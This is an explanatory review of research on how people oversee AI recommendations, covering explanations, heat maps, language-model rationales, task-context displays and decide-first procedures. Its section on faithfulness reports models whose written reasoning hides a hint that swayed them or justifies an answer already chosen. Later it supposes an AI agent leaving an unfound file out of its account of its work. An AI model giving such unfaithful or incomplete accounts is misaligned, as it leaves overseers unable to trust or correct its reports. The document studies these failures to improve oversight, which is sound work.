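The case for explanations is that wrong recommendations often have bad reasons, and an expert can recognise a bad reason without already knowing the right answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a lung cancer diagnosis system that highlights something outside the lung. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic transparent enough for clinicians to review.

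This works only if the reviewer can easily tell the explanation of a wrong recommendation from that of a right one. A small difference is not enough. Suppose the head-scan software is right on 900 of 1,000 scans, and its explanation looks odd for 10% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The doctor will see 110 odd explanations, 90 of them for right answers. Overturning all 110 would correct 20 errors but spoil 90 right answers. The other 80 errors would have explanations that look sensible.

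Fok and Weld describe two problems with explanations. A system can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, so the reviewer doesn't suspect an error. It can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, so a reviewer who rejects the reason also rejects the answer. A reviewer who avoids the second mistake still has to solve the case from scratch.

### Highlighted words and heat maps

Many early experiments seemed to support explanations, because people who received them did better than people working alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in the experiments it reviewed, the AI alone would have done better still, so explanations could have raised accuracy just by persuading people to accept more of the AI's answers.

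They therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. The workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either words that LIME had picked out or a justification that one of the researchers had written or selected.

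On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the highlighted words scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. Overall, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

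The book reviews were an exception, as explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% in the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those errors easily, and that seeing a few clear mistakes taught them to rely on the AI less.

Clinicians have also followed an AI when its explanation gave them reason to doubt it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their unaided accuracy was 73.0%. Each clinician then saw three cases with predictions from a standard AI and three with predictions from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions, in the form of heat maps on the chest X-rays.

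| Change from unaided accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. In an X-ray example from the University of Michigan, the model highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density, which is a sign of age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it. They had the symptoms, laboratory results and X-ray, so the task context alone did not prevent the error.

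With the biased AI, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval of −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have done nothing or recovered more than half of the loss. According to the university's account, Jabbour thinks the problem is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A bright patch on a collarbone shows a doctor which part of the image the model relied on, but the doctor still has to work out that the model was estimating age.

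Heat maps add little even when the AI is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added to the prediction, but the gain from the heat map was not significant. The same review reports that 118 non-experts rated counterfactual images above LIME for understanding, trust and satisfaction, though those ratings don't show whether anyone caught more errors.

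Explanations can also make people override an AI more often without making their overrides more accurate. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* describes an experiment by Maria De-Arteaga's team in which an AI predicted from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gendered words than when it highlighted words relevant to the job. Their overrides were no more accurate, so the highlights shifted participants' criterion without improving their sensitivity.

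When a study finds that explanations improve accuracy, it also matters whether the AI's advice was sometimes wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, so any explanation that made people follow the advice more often would have improved accuracy.

### When checking is easier than doing the task

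In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that whether people ignore an explanation depends on how they weigh the effort of checking it against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of accepting the AI's answer unchecked. If checking the explanation is about as much work as solving the problem, many people will accept the answer without doing either.

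The researchers tested this with 731 people over five experiments. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, and others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The drawn route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest (50 by 50 squares), because following a line is far quicker than searching the maze. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") did not help because it was hard to trace. When the line changed colour after hitting a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw that version.

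People also overrelied on the AI less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. But the bonus that Beck and colleagues offered had no measurable effect, perhaps because effort helps only when it can reveal the AI's error, as tracing a route through a maze can.

The maze experiments show that explanations can work, but under favorable conditions. The researchers made every wrong route cross a wall, so anyone who checked a wrong answer could see the error. A heat map gives the reviewer no such visible sign when the AI has missed a bleed.

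Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the experiments with Bansal, generalized the idea, arguing that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of the 29 earlier results they compared, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. The combination also outperformed either alone in three of the other 24, but in those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence did too.

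That pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were known. Their theory is more convincing when it distinguishes between explanations that look similar. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but a highlighted sentence of praise is not enough to confirm that a film review is positive, because the next paragraph may say the film was terrible. Similarly, a line through a maze proves that an exit can be reached, but not that it is the nearest one. Fok and Weld expect that a person choosing the nearest of three exits would need to see the shortest route to each.

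Many decisions that organisations want people to review are forecasts, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. No explanation lets a reviewer verify a forecast at the time of the decision, because the outcome partly depends on information that neither the reviewer nor the AI has.

### Rationales from language models

Language models can now write a fluent explanation for almost any recommendation, including a wrong one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict from short profiles whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and three-quarters also saw its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

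None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive style did not raise reliance further, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. A designer therefore can't solve the problem just by removing persuasive language. Fok and Weld's account would predict this result, because the tasks were forecasts that no explanation can verify.

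The best recent evidence for explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten LSAT questions with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were correct. Each student saw one of four kinds of support.

| What students saw | Final accuracy | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected |
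|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, as defenders of explanation hope. They were also the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the passage. The expert explanations, taken from Bansal and colleagues' experiments, were at most two sentences long and may have given students less to check.

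This is a success, but it rests on 20 students per group and the explanations of only four wrong answers. A few unusually obvious errors could account for much of the improvement. No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the students did better than they would have without it. Even the best group corrected no more than half of the AI's errors.

The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer. After the explanation, it was 48.8%, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. In a second experiment, students who saw a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those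 who saw probabilities, although the differences between groups were not quite significant (p = 0.055). Cohen and colleagues suggest that words are a poor fit for a problem about shapes. The two tasks also used different AI models, which may explain part of the contrast.

The content of an explanation also matters. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model. In the same work, links to sources, which let people check an answer against material the model did not write, helped them reject wrong answers.

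Readers miss many flaws in written reasoning even when asked to look for them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one moral judgement about a picture and a short scenario, along with a model's reasoning. The researchers had planted a flaw in most of the reasoning texts. Workers reported an error in 69.0% of texts that contradicted themselves, 66.3% of those with invented details, 39.4% of those with a missing step and 15.5% of sound texts. These rates give a *d′* of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for inventions and 0.75 for omissions, using the sensitivity formula given earlier. Omissions were also the most common flaw in the models' unaltered reasoning.

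A confident tone made workers less likely to report an error, but barely affected how much they trusted the model or agreed with it. A survey of users' trust would therefore have missed the effect. The scenarios had no clear right answer, so the experiment measured whether people noticed bad reasoning, not whether they then made a bad decision.

An invented detail in an AI's explanation can be easy to catch for a reviewer who has the case file. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the errors planted in the trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan. The patient's symptoms and blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disorder that weakens the muscles. The AI argued for ALS instead and cited an electrical muscle test. Its rationale sounded well supported, but a doctor who checked the file would have found no such test.

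### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes what produced the answer. Language models' written reasoning is often unfaithful. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer. These models write a "thinking" text before the answer that users see. Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer.

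In 55.4% of these cases, the thinking text contained words related to the hint but the visible answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither contained such words. Someone who read only the answer would have found no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of cases. The share in which only the thinking text mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models.

Young's keyword search is a crude test, because a text can mention a professor without stating that the professor's opinion decided the answer. Results can also depend heavily on the method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two ways of classifying the same models' reasoning gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but many answers clearly leave out something that influenced them.

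The order of steps in an explanation can also mislead a reviewer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the written steps of nine models with their internal signals and found that the models had often settled on an answer well before the text reached it. A careful argument that seems to lead to a conclusion may therefore be a justification of an answer the model had already chosen.

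An AI's answer can be correct even when its reasoning is invalid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used school mathematics problems for which a program could check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the model's correct answers came with invalid reasoning. A reviewer who rejected an answer whenever a step failed would have rejected all of these correct answers.

Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. A radiologist may recognise a bleed at a glance and only afterwards point out the features that prove it. A colleague can still check those features, even though the radiologist didn't use them to find the bleed. A reviewer can likewise check a model's argument about an LSAT passage, even if the model didn't reach its answer that way. But checking gets harder as the text gets longer. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks*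 (2026) found long chains of thought repetitive and hard to follow, and some resorted to web searches or their own knowledge to check the steps.

Faithfulness matters much more when someone wants to judge the model itself. A clinician who sees one heat map centred on a patient's bones may dismiss it as a quirk, while an auditor who sees a hundred of them can work out that the model has learned to recognise age. In some of LIME's original experiments, non-experts used its explanations to judge models, picking which of two would work better on new data and improving an unreliable text classifier by changing the features it used. An auditor who relies on explanations needs them to be faithful, because reading more cases won't reveal an influence that the explanations never show.

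## Showing the reviewer the task context

To check an explanation, a reviewer needs to know the facts of the case. Divya Srivastava and Karen Feigh, engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, propose showing reviewers those facts before they see the recommendation. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), they argue that people who understand the situation can often tell when advice does not fit it, even if they do not know how the system works. They and their colleagues tested this by having people land simulated probes on Mars.

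### The argument

The argument starts from the OODA loop, a model of decision-making that the US Air Force officer John Boyd devised. In this model, a person observes the situation, orients themselves by working out what the observations mean, decides what to do, and acts. Srivastava and Feigh also call the orienting step "judgement". Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A good decision depends on observing the situation and judging what it means.
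2. AI recommendation systems usually do the observing and judging themselves, then suggest a decision for a person to approve or veto.
3. A person who has not judged the situation has little basis for telling when the suggestion doesn't fit it, and so tends to accept it.
4. An explanation that arrives with the suggestion doesn't solve this, because the person has to work backwards from the AI's answer to the situation.
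5. The system's inputs already describe the situation, so designers can show them to the person before the recommendation appears.

Suppose software analyzes a patient's record and shows the doctor only a low risk score for a bleed. The doctor has nothing to compare the score with. A doctor who had first read that the patient is 82, hit her head and takes blood thinners would expect a higher risk, so the low score would look odd.

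The first step draws on naturalistic decision making, a field that studies how people decide in demanding real situations. Srivastava and Feigh (2022) note in slides on their first experiment that, according to this research, the decision is often trivial once people have spent enough time understanding the situation. Zhang also argues, in a dissertation on AI decision support, that the AI's recommendation should come only at the end of the decision process.

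The third step is the most open to doubt. People need context to judge the situation, but they may see it and still not judge for themselves. Dratsch's radiologists could see the mammogram when they accepted wrong categories, and the Greek teachers had a list of the right and wrong answers. Showing context should therefore help most where reviewers currently see little besides the recommendation, or where something also makes them use what they see.

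Human-factors researchers call this kind of understanding *situation awareness*. *Future Needs for Science-Driven Geospatial and Temporal Extravehicular Activity Planning and Execution* quotes the engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which has three parts: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a doctor perceives that the patient takes blood thinners, comprehends that a bleed would be hard to stop, and projects that a small one could grow overnight.

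*Shared* situation awareness means that the members of a team have the same understanding of the information they need. Feigh's group applies the term to a person and an AI, and measures it by how often the two reach the same answer before the person sees the AI's. This measure makes sense only when the AI is right, because someone who understands the situation better should agree less often with an AI that is wrong.

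Showing the task context doesn't require access to the model. A hospital can show its doctors the fall and the blood thinners even if the vendor keeps the algorithm secret. LIME and SHAP don't need to look inside the model either, but they have to run it many times for each case. The hospital does need to know which information the software uses, and a vendor might keep that secret too.

Reviewers may need more than the task context. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) treats three things as separate design requirements: enough information about the developing event to intervene effectively, an explanation of the recommendation, and a notice when the problem is beyond the system's ability.

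### Landing with an AI that is always right

Participants in the Mars experiments played the commander of an orbiting spacecraft, who had to decide whether to land a probe along a proposed path or abort. Six charts described the path, including the probe's speed at each height and how hot it would get, and used shading to mark safe, risky and dangerous values. Participants recorded a decision, saw the recommendation of an "AI Mission Computer", then made a final decision. They had no time limit. The AI was a fixed script, so the researchers controlled when it was wrong.

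All participants saw the charts, but some first saw three screens of task context, which showed the positions of GPS satellites, the dust storms near the landing site and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. These participants judged whether conditions were safe or risky, then learned the AI's assessment before moving on to the charts.

The first experiment in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2022) had 90 online participants. Each landed ten probes with advice from an AI that was always right. A third of them saw no task context, a third saw it, and a third saw it and answered a question about each screen. Half of all participants also had to rate each chart.

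Before seeing the AI's recommendation, most people without context gave answers that matched it on 60–85% of landings, compared with 80–95% for most people with context (p = 0.0001). The AI was always right, so these figures also measure accuracy, and context clearly improved people's own judgement. After seeing the recommendation, people without context caught up by switching to the AI's answer, and all groups were right on about 90% of landings, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.93).

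Srivastava and colleagues describe that switching as over-reliance, but every switch corrected a mistake. Deferring was the best policy in this experiment, since anyone who always accepted the AI's answer would have scored 100%, about ten points more than the average participant in any group. The result still shows that people without context depended more on the AI being right, which would be a problem if it made errors.

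### Landing with an AI that fails in bad weather

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested this next. It repeated the experiment with 90 new people and an AI that was right on only 60% of landings. The AI failed under particular weather conditions, but participants did not know this.

When the AI was wrong, people who had more context agreed with it less often in their final decisions (p = 0.0006). Agreement with wrong recommendations fell towards 40% as context increased, while agreement with correct ones rose towards 100%. This is the strongest evidence in the series for showing task context, because it concerns the cases where a human check matters. But the remedy was far from complete, since even the best-informed participants accepted around two in five wrong recommendations.

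Final agreement with the AI over all landings did not differ significantly (p = 0.08), but this is weak evidence against the method. Suppose one person accepts 90% of right recommendations and 60% of wrong ones, and another accepts 93% of right ones and 40% of wrong ones. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the first person agrees with it on 78% of landings and is accurate on 70%, while the second agrees on 72% and is accurate on 80%. Overall agreement changes little because the second person accepts more of the good advice and less of the bad, and these differences partly cancel.

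The paper's conclusions about confidence go further than its data. Srivastava and colleagues write that a lack of context leaves people less confident in their own performance and leads to "a blind deference to an AI model that the human cannot understand". The confidence claim rests on a workload questionnaire that asked people how well they thought they had done. With the flawed AI, context made no significant difference to those ratings (F = 0.53). The ratings also covered overall success across ten landings with an AI, whereas a reviewer's willingness to maintain a judgement the AI disagrees with depends on confidence in that particular judgement.

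People without context all recorded their own decision before seeing the AI's, and they rejected enough bad advice to get about 70% of landings right, 10 percentage points more than the AI alone. "Blind deference" is therefore also too strong a term for what they did. They lacked information that would have made their own decisions better.

The summary of the journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, adds that participants could pinpoint the limits of the AI's abilities. But the published measures include no question about when the AI failed. Participants could have rejected a bad recommendation because that landing looked dangerous, without noticing that the AI always failed in the same weather. The difference matters because someone who has noticed the pattern can warn colleagues or ask the developer to fix it.

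A third experiment varied how abstractly the screens presented the context. Srivastava and Feigh report that performance, shared awareness and trust did not decline at any level of abstraction, and conclude that the benefit does not depend on a particular set of pictures.

### Context compared with an explanation

The fourth experiment tested whether context works as well as an explanation. It used data from 180 people in four groups, all of whom worked with the AI that was right 60% of the time.

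| Group | Before the first decision | With the AI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Charts | No explanation |
| Context | Context screens, then charts | No explanation |
| Explanation | Charts | One-sentence explanation |
| Both | Context screens, then charts | One-sentence explanation |

The explanation cited two or three charts as support for the recommendation, for example by saying that the heating looked risky and the acceleration particularly bad. When the AI was wrong, those charts were ambiguous or contradicted its recommendation.

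People with neither aid made the right final decision on about 70% of landings. The groups given the task context, an explanation or both averaged about 80%. Each of these groups did significantly better than the group with neither, but they did not differ significantly from one another, so giving people both aids brought no clear gain over giving them one.

Participants who saw only the explanation switched to the AI's answer somewhat more often than those who saw context, with or without an explanation. This is the main evidence for the claim that context protects people from overreliance better than explanations do.

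All three aids made the task more mentally demanding than having no aid. People with an aid rated their own performance slightly higher, but the difference was not significant, so the paper's claim that both methods improved confidence has little support. Trust in the AI did not differ significantly either. Participants took longer when they had more to read, though rating the charts one by one added most of the extra time. The paper reports that the group with no aid took roughly three seconds per landing, which is too short to read six charts and is probably a mistake in the units.

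### Problems with the comparison

The evidence on switching is weaker than it looks. Srivastava and Feigh report p < 0.0001 for the difference between the groups, but their test statistic, F(3, 172) = 3.469, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test also compares all four groups at once, so it doesn't establish that context and explanation differ from each other.

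Switching includes switches to right answers, so it is also not the same as overreliance. Participants saw the explanation only after recording their first decision. If the first decisions of the group with explanations were about as accurate as those of the group with nothing, the explanation must have helped them decide when to switch, because they finished ten points ahead. On this reading, they depended on the AI more than the context group did but used it about as well.

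Context and explanation may not be equally good, even though the difference between them wasn't significant. The paper doesn't give the group sizes, but if there were 45 people in each, with ten landings per person, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be roughly 5 percentage points, so either aid could be several points better than the other.

The four groups also didn't come from one randomised experiment. The researchers reused data from the earlier work for the groups shown nothing or only the context, and recruited new people for the two groups shown explanations. The entry standard may have changed in between. According to Srivastava and Feigh's slides on the first experiment, participants had to get two of the last three practice landings and five of six questions about the context right, while the 2024 paper gives the standard as five of six practice landings.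 If the newer recruits faced a stricter test, the people shown explanations may have been more able.

Unlike ordinary context, the context screens also showed participants whether the AI considered the conditions safe or risky, and this assessment was always right. Someone who had just read that conditions were risky might notice that a recommendation to land did not fit. Part of the benefit could therefore have come from a second piece of AI advice that was never wrong. Participants also had to judge the conditions themselves, so part could have come from making that judgement rather than from seeing the information.

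The conditions also favoured explanations. Anyone could compare the charts the AI cited with those on the screen, and when the AI was wrong, the charts did not support its case. Fok and Weld's account predicts that explanations will help in this situation.

The most serious limitation is that the researchers made the AI's errors depend on the weather and then showed participants the weather. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they also made the errors detectable by novices. Real commanders would know far more about landings than people with six practice rounds. They might benefit less from the screens because they would have checked the same information anyway, or more because they could interpret it better.

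It is also unclear whether the flawed AI helped people who had the context. In the first experiment, people with context were right on 80–95% of landings before they saw any recommendation. With the flawed AI, people with context ended up right on about 80%. If the landings were about equally hard, the flawed recommendations didn't help and may have made people less accurate. The context would then have made people good enough to land the probe without the AI.

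### Why knowing the weather can help

Context can improve a reviewer's own judgement of the case, as it did in the first experiment, or it can help them recognise the kind of case in which the AI tends to fail. An idealised example separates these two effects.

Suppose an AI judges landings and is always right in calm weather and always wrong in storms, and 60% of landings happen in calm weather. A reviewer who always defers to the AI is right 60% of the time. A reviewer who knows the weather and the pattern can accept the AI's answer in calm weather and do the opposite in storms, and so be right every time without being able to judge the landings themselves. Seeing the weather doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't know the pattern, unless it improves their own judgement.

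Real errors are rarely so neat. For a yes/no decision, let *p*_w be the share of cases with weather *w*, and *a*_w the AI's accuracy in that weather. A person who knows these accuracies, but can't judge the landing itself, should accept the AI's answer wherever *a*_w is above one half and reverse it elsewhere, which gives

best accuracy = Σ *p*_w × max(*a*_w, 1 − *a*_w).

The table applies this to four AIs that are each right 60% of the time overall.

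| AI's accuracy in calm weather (60% of cases) | AI's accuracy in storms (40% of cases) | Always deferring | Best use of the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 80% | 30% | 60% | 76% |
| 65% | 52.5% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The weather helps predict the errors of the AI that is 65% accurate in calm weather and 52.5% accurate in storms, but knowing the weather doesn't help a reviewer who has no other information. The AI is right more often than not even in a storm, so that reviewer never has a reason to reverse its answer.

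A reviewer with some skill can benefit sooner. If they are right on 60% of landings in storms, they should use their own judgement in storms and the AI's in calm weather, which gives an accuracy of 63%. This applies the earlier rule for disagreements, to side with whichever party is more accurate, to each kind of case separately.

The participants scored 80%, halfway between the 60% they would have scored by always deferring and the 100% they could have scored by using the pattern. They had little chance to learn the pattern, because they received feedback during the six practice rounds but not during the ten that counted. After practice, they could recognise a failure only if they already trusted their own reading of the landing.

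The clinicians misled by Jabbour and colleagues' biased models didn't know the pattern either. Knowing that a patient is 85 gives a clinician no reason to distrust a prediction of pneumonia unless the clinician also knows that the model treats old age as a sign of pneumonia.

### Information that the AI lacks

The Mars screens gave people the same information that the AI supposedly used. That can help people catch errors where the system has the right facts but draws the wrong conclusion. But a system can also go wrong because its inputs are incomplete. If a patient's blood thinners are missing from the electronic record, showing the doctor the software's inputs will not reveal them, although asking the patient might.

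*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a reason to worry about showing reviewers exactly what the AI used. In its model, the human and the AI each draw on part of a common pool of information, and their parts can overlap. The human may also show *correlation neglect*, treating two opinions as independent evidence when they rest on the same facts, and so count the shared facts twice. When the overlap is large, this mistake can do so much harm that AI assistance is never the best arrangement, and the decision should go to either the human or the AI alone.

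The program from the last section that estimates the risk of a bleed shows how this happens. For an 82-year-old on blood thinners, it gives 14% if the drugs are left out of its input and 30% if they are included. Suppose a doctor knows the patient takes them but sees only the estimate. If they were left out, the doctor should raise the 14% to 30%. If they were included, the doctor should keep the 30%. But a doctor who sees 30%, wrongly assumes the drugs were left out, and raises the odds by the same factor will end up at 53%.

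Reviewers make that error because they don't know what the AI has taken into account, so it may help to show them which information the AI used. Fügener and Schiffels (2021) proposed studying this in surgery planning, where an AI predicts how long an operation will take and a physician makes the final estimate. They suggested that contextual information could help the physician work out which facts the prediction already includes.

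So the Bayesian model is consistent with the case for showing context. Having the same facts as the AI helps a reviewer check its conclusion, while a reviewer who averages their own estimate with the AI's benefits from knowing something different and has to avoid counting the shared facts twice. The Mars task required only checking, since the people had no facts that the AI lacked.

People who choose which cases to hand over to an AI also need to understand both the task and the system. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), participants could delegate individual cases to an AI, and contextual information about the AI and the task domain improved the combined results of the person and the AI. Feigh's group has since studied a more complicated arrangement, in which people supervise decision-making teams. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2026 experimental paper by Narayanan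 and Feigh, *Designing for oversight*, on how AI dependency and the abstraction of information affect these supervisors.

### Too much context, or context that does not help

Gaube and colleagues list three requirements for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, the person must detect it, and they must interpret it correctly. Showing the task context meets the first requirement, but the reviewer must still meet the other two.

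Detection becomes harder as the amount of information grows. The Mars participants had three context screens and unlimited time to read them. A patient's record may have hundreds of entries, and the one that matters might be a single line about a new prescription. Another version of the delegation paper, *On the Effect of Contextual Information on Human Delegation Behavior* (2024), cites research in which more information led to worse decisions, partly because overloaded people overlook or misread critical details.

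Srivastava and Feigh are more optimistic. They conclude from the abstraction experiment that context helps even in "overwhelming levels of detail". But that experiment used the same landing task, where every screen showed something relevant. A medical record is harder mainly because most of it has nothing to do with the decision. Someone has to choose what to show, and may leave out the fact that would have exposed the error.

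Reviewers can fail to interpret the right information even when they can see it. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study had the reporting rules on the screen but missed most of the errors that required understanding them. A novice can make sense of a chart of dust storms after a short training video, but a doctor who has rarely seen a small bleed may not know what the swelling around it means.

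Sometimes nothing in the context predicts the AI's errors. A neural network may fail on scans that look ordinary to a radiologist, for reasons nobody has identified. The context can still improve the radiologist's own reading, but there is little more context to give a radiologist who already has the scan and the patient's history.

### Context that comes from the AI

The Mars researchers supplied the context themselves, and it was always accurate. Many reviewers get the context from the AI they are supposed to check. A doctor may read an AI's summary of a long record, and a manager may read an AI agent's account of what it found. Anything the AI overlooked can be missing from both its recommendation and the context.

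In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants chose between two plans for uncrewed vehicles with help from an automated recommender. They used its advice more accurately when a detailed display showed which environmental factors went into the recommendation and how each one changed a vehicle's scores. Information about the recommender's confidence did not help. The display combined context (facts about the environment) with explanation (the recommender's calculation), so the result doesn't show how much the context alone helped.

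*Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes a similar task in which the recommender was right 80% of the time. When it missed a relevant factor, the display left out that factor's symbol, and the score looked like any other. A miscalculated factor still appeared, with the wrong number beside it. Participants could question a number they saw, but they could notice a missing factor only if they knew from another source that it applied.

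Language models can omit information they are capable of reporting. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026), four models read 64 written radiology cases, each containing a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked to report all clinically significant findings, the models mentioned the life-threatening finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the four models mentioned it in 8%, 9%, 48% and 53% of cases. When asked to report only the nodule, none of them mentioned it in any case.

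That the models were only following instructions is a fair defence when the instruction says to mention nothing else. It is a weaker defence when a doctor asks for a detailed work-up of a nodule, which is an ordinary request. Either way, a report that covers the nodule thoroughly and omits the collapsed lung looks complete to the reviewer.

The size of the gap varied widely by model, from minimal to complete across the seven models in Shin's full study. One flagship model reliably reported safety findings regardless of the task. Other language models judged whether each answer mentioned the finding, and Shin spot-checked their judgments. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show how often a doctor would have caught the omission by reading the case.

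Reviewers can have the same weakness. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest CT for nodules failed to report an image of a gorilla that the researchers had added. In another, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma. A doctor given the raw scan and a narrow question could therefore miss the same finding as an AI given the same question.

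An AI agent's account of its own work could have the same kind of gap. If the agent could not find a file and leaves this out of its account, a manager will judge the analysis as if it covered all the data.

In Shin's cases, instructing the AI to report all significant findings recovered nearly everything. Shin also had a second AI process review each case with an open-ended question, and it restored every omitted finding in a test of 24 scenarios. This is encouraging, but the test was small and each case had one planted danger. With a real patient's record, an AI that reports everything possibly significant may produce a list so long that the reviewer misses the important item.

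A safer check uses information that does not pass through the AI. Gaube and colleagues describe air traffic controllers who compare an AI's alerts with physical flight strips and reports from ground staff. They also describe people with diabetes whose devices adjust their insulin based on a glucose sensor. If the sensor is wrong, so is the device's display. But a patient who feels shaky or sweaty while the display shows a normal level has a reason to doubt it, and can test a drop of blood from a finger.

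## Review procedures that keep the reviewer judging

A doctor can have the full record on the screen without forming a view of the case, so designers have tried changing the steps of the review as well as the information it includes. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves, such as having them decide before they see the AI's answer, and those that help them understand how reliable the AI is, such as showing a confidence score.

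### Deciding first

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer is an idea borrowed from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's quick first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this procedure and two others meant to make people think, with 199 online participants. People looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

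In some conditions, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing conditions, they either decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
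| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

People followed the AI's wrong suggestions 64% of the time when they saw them immediately and 48% of the time under a forcing procedure. Forcing therefore reduced overreliance, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the three-quarters of questions the AI got right. Anyone who had accepted every suggestion would have scored 75%, well above the average under any procedure.

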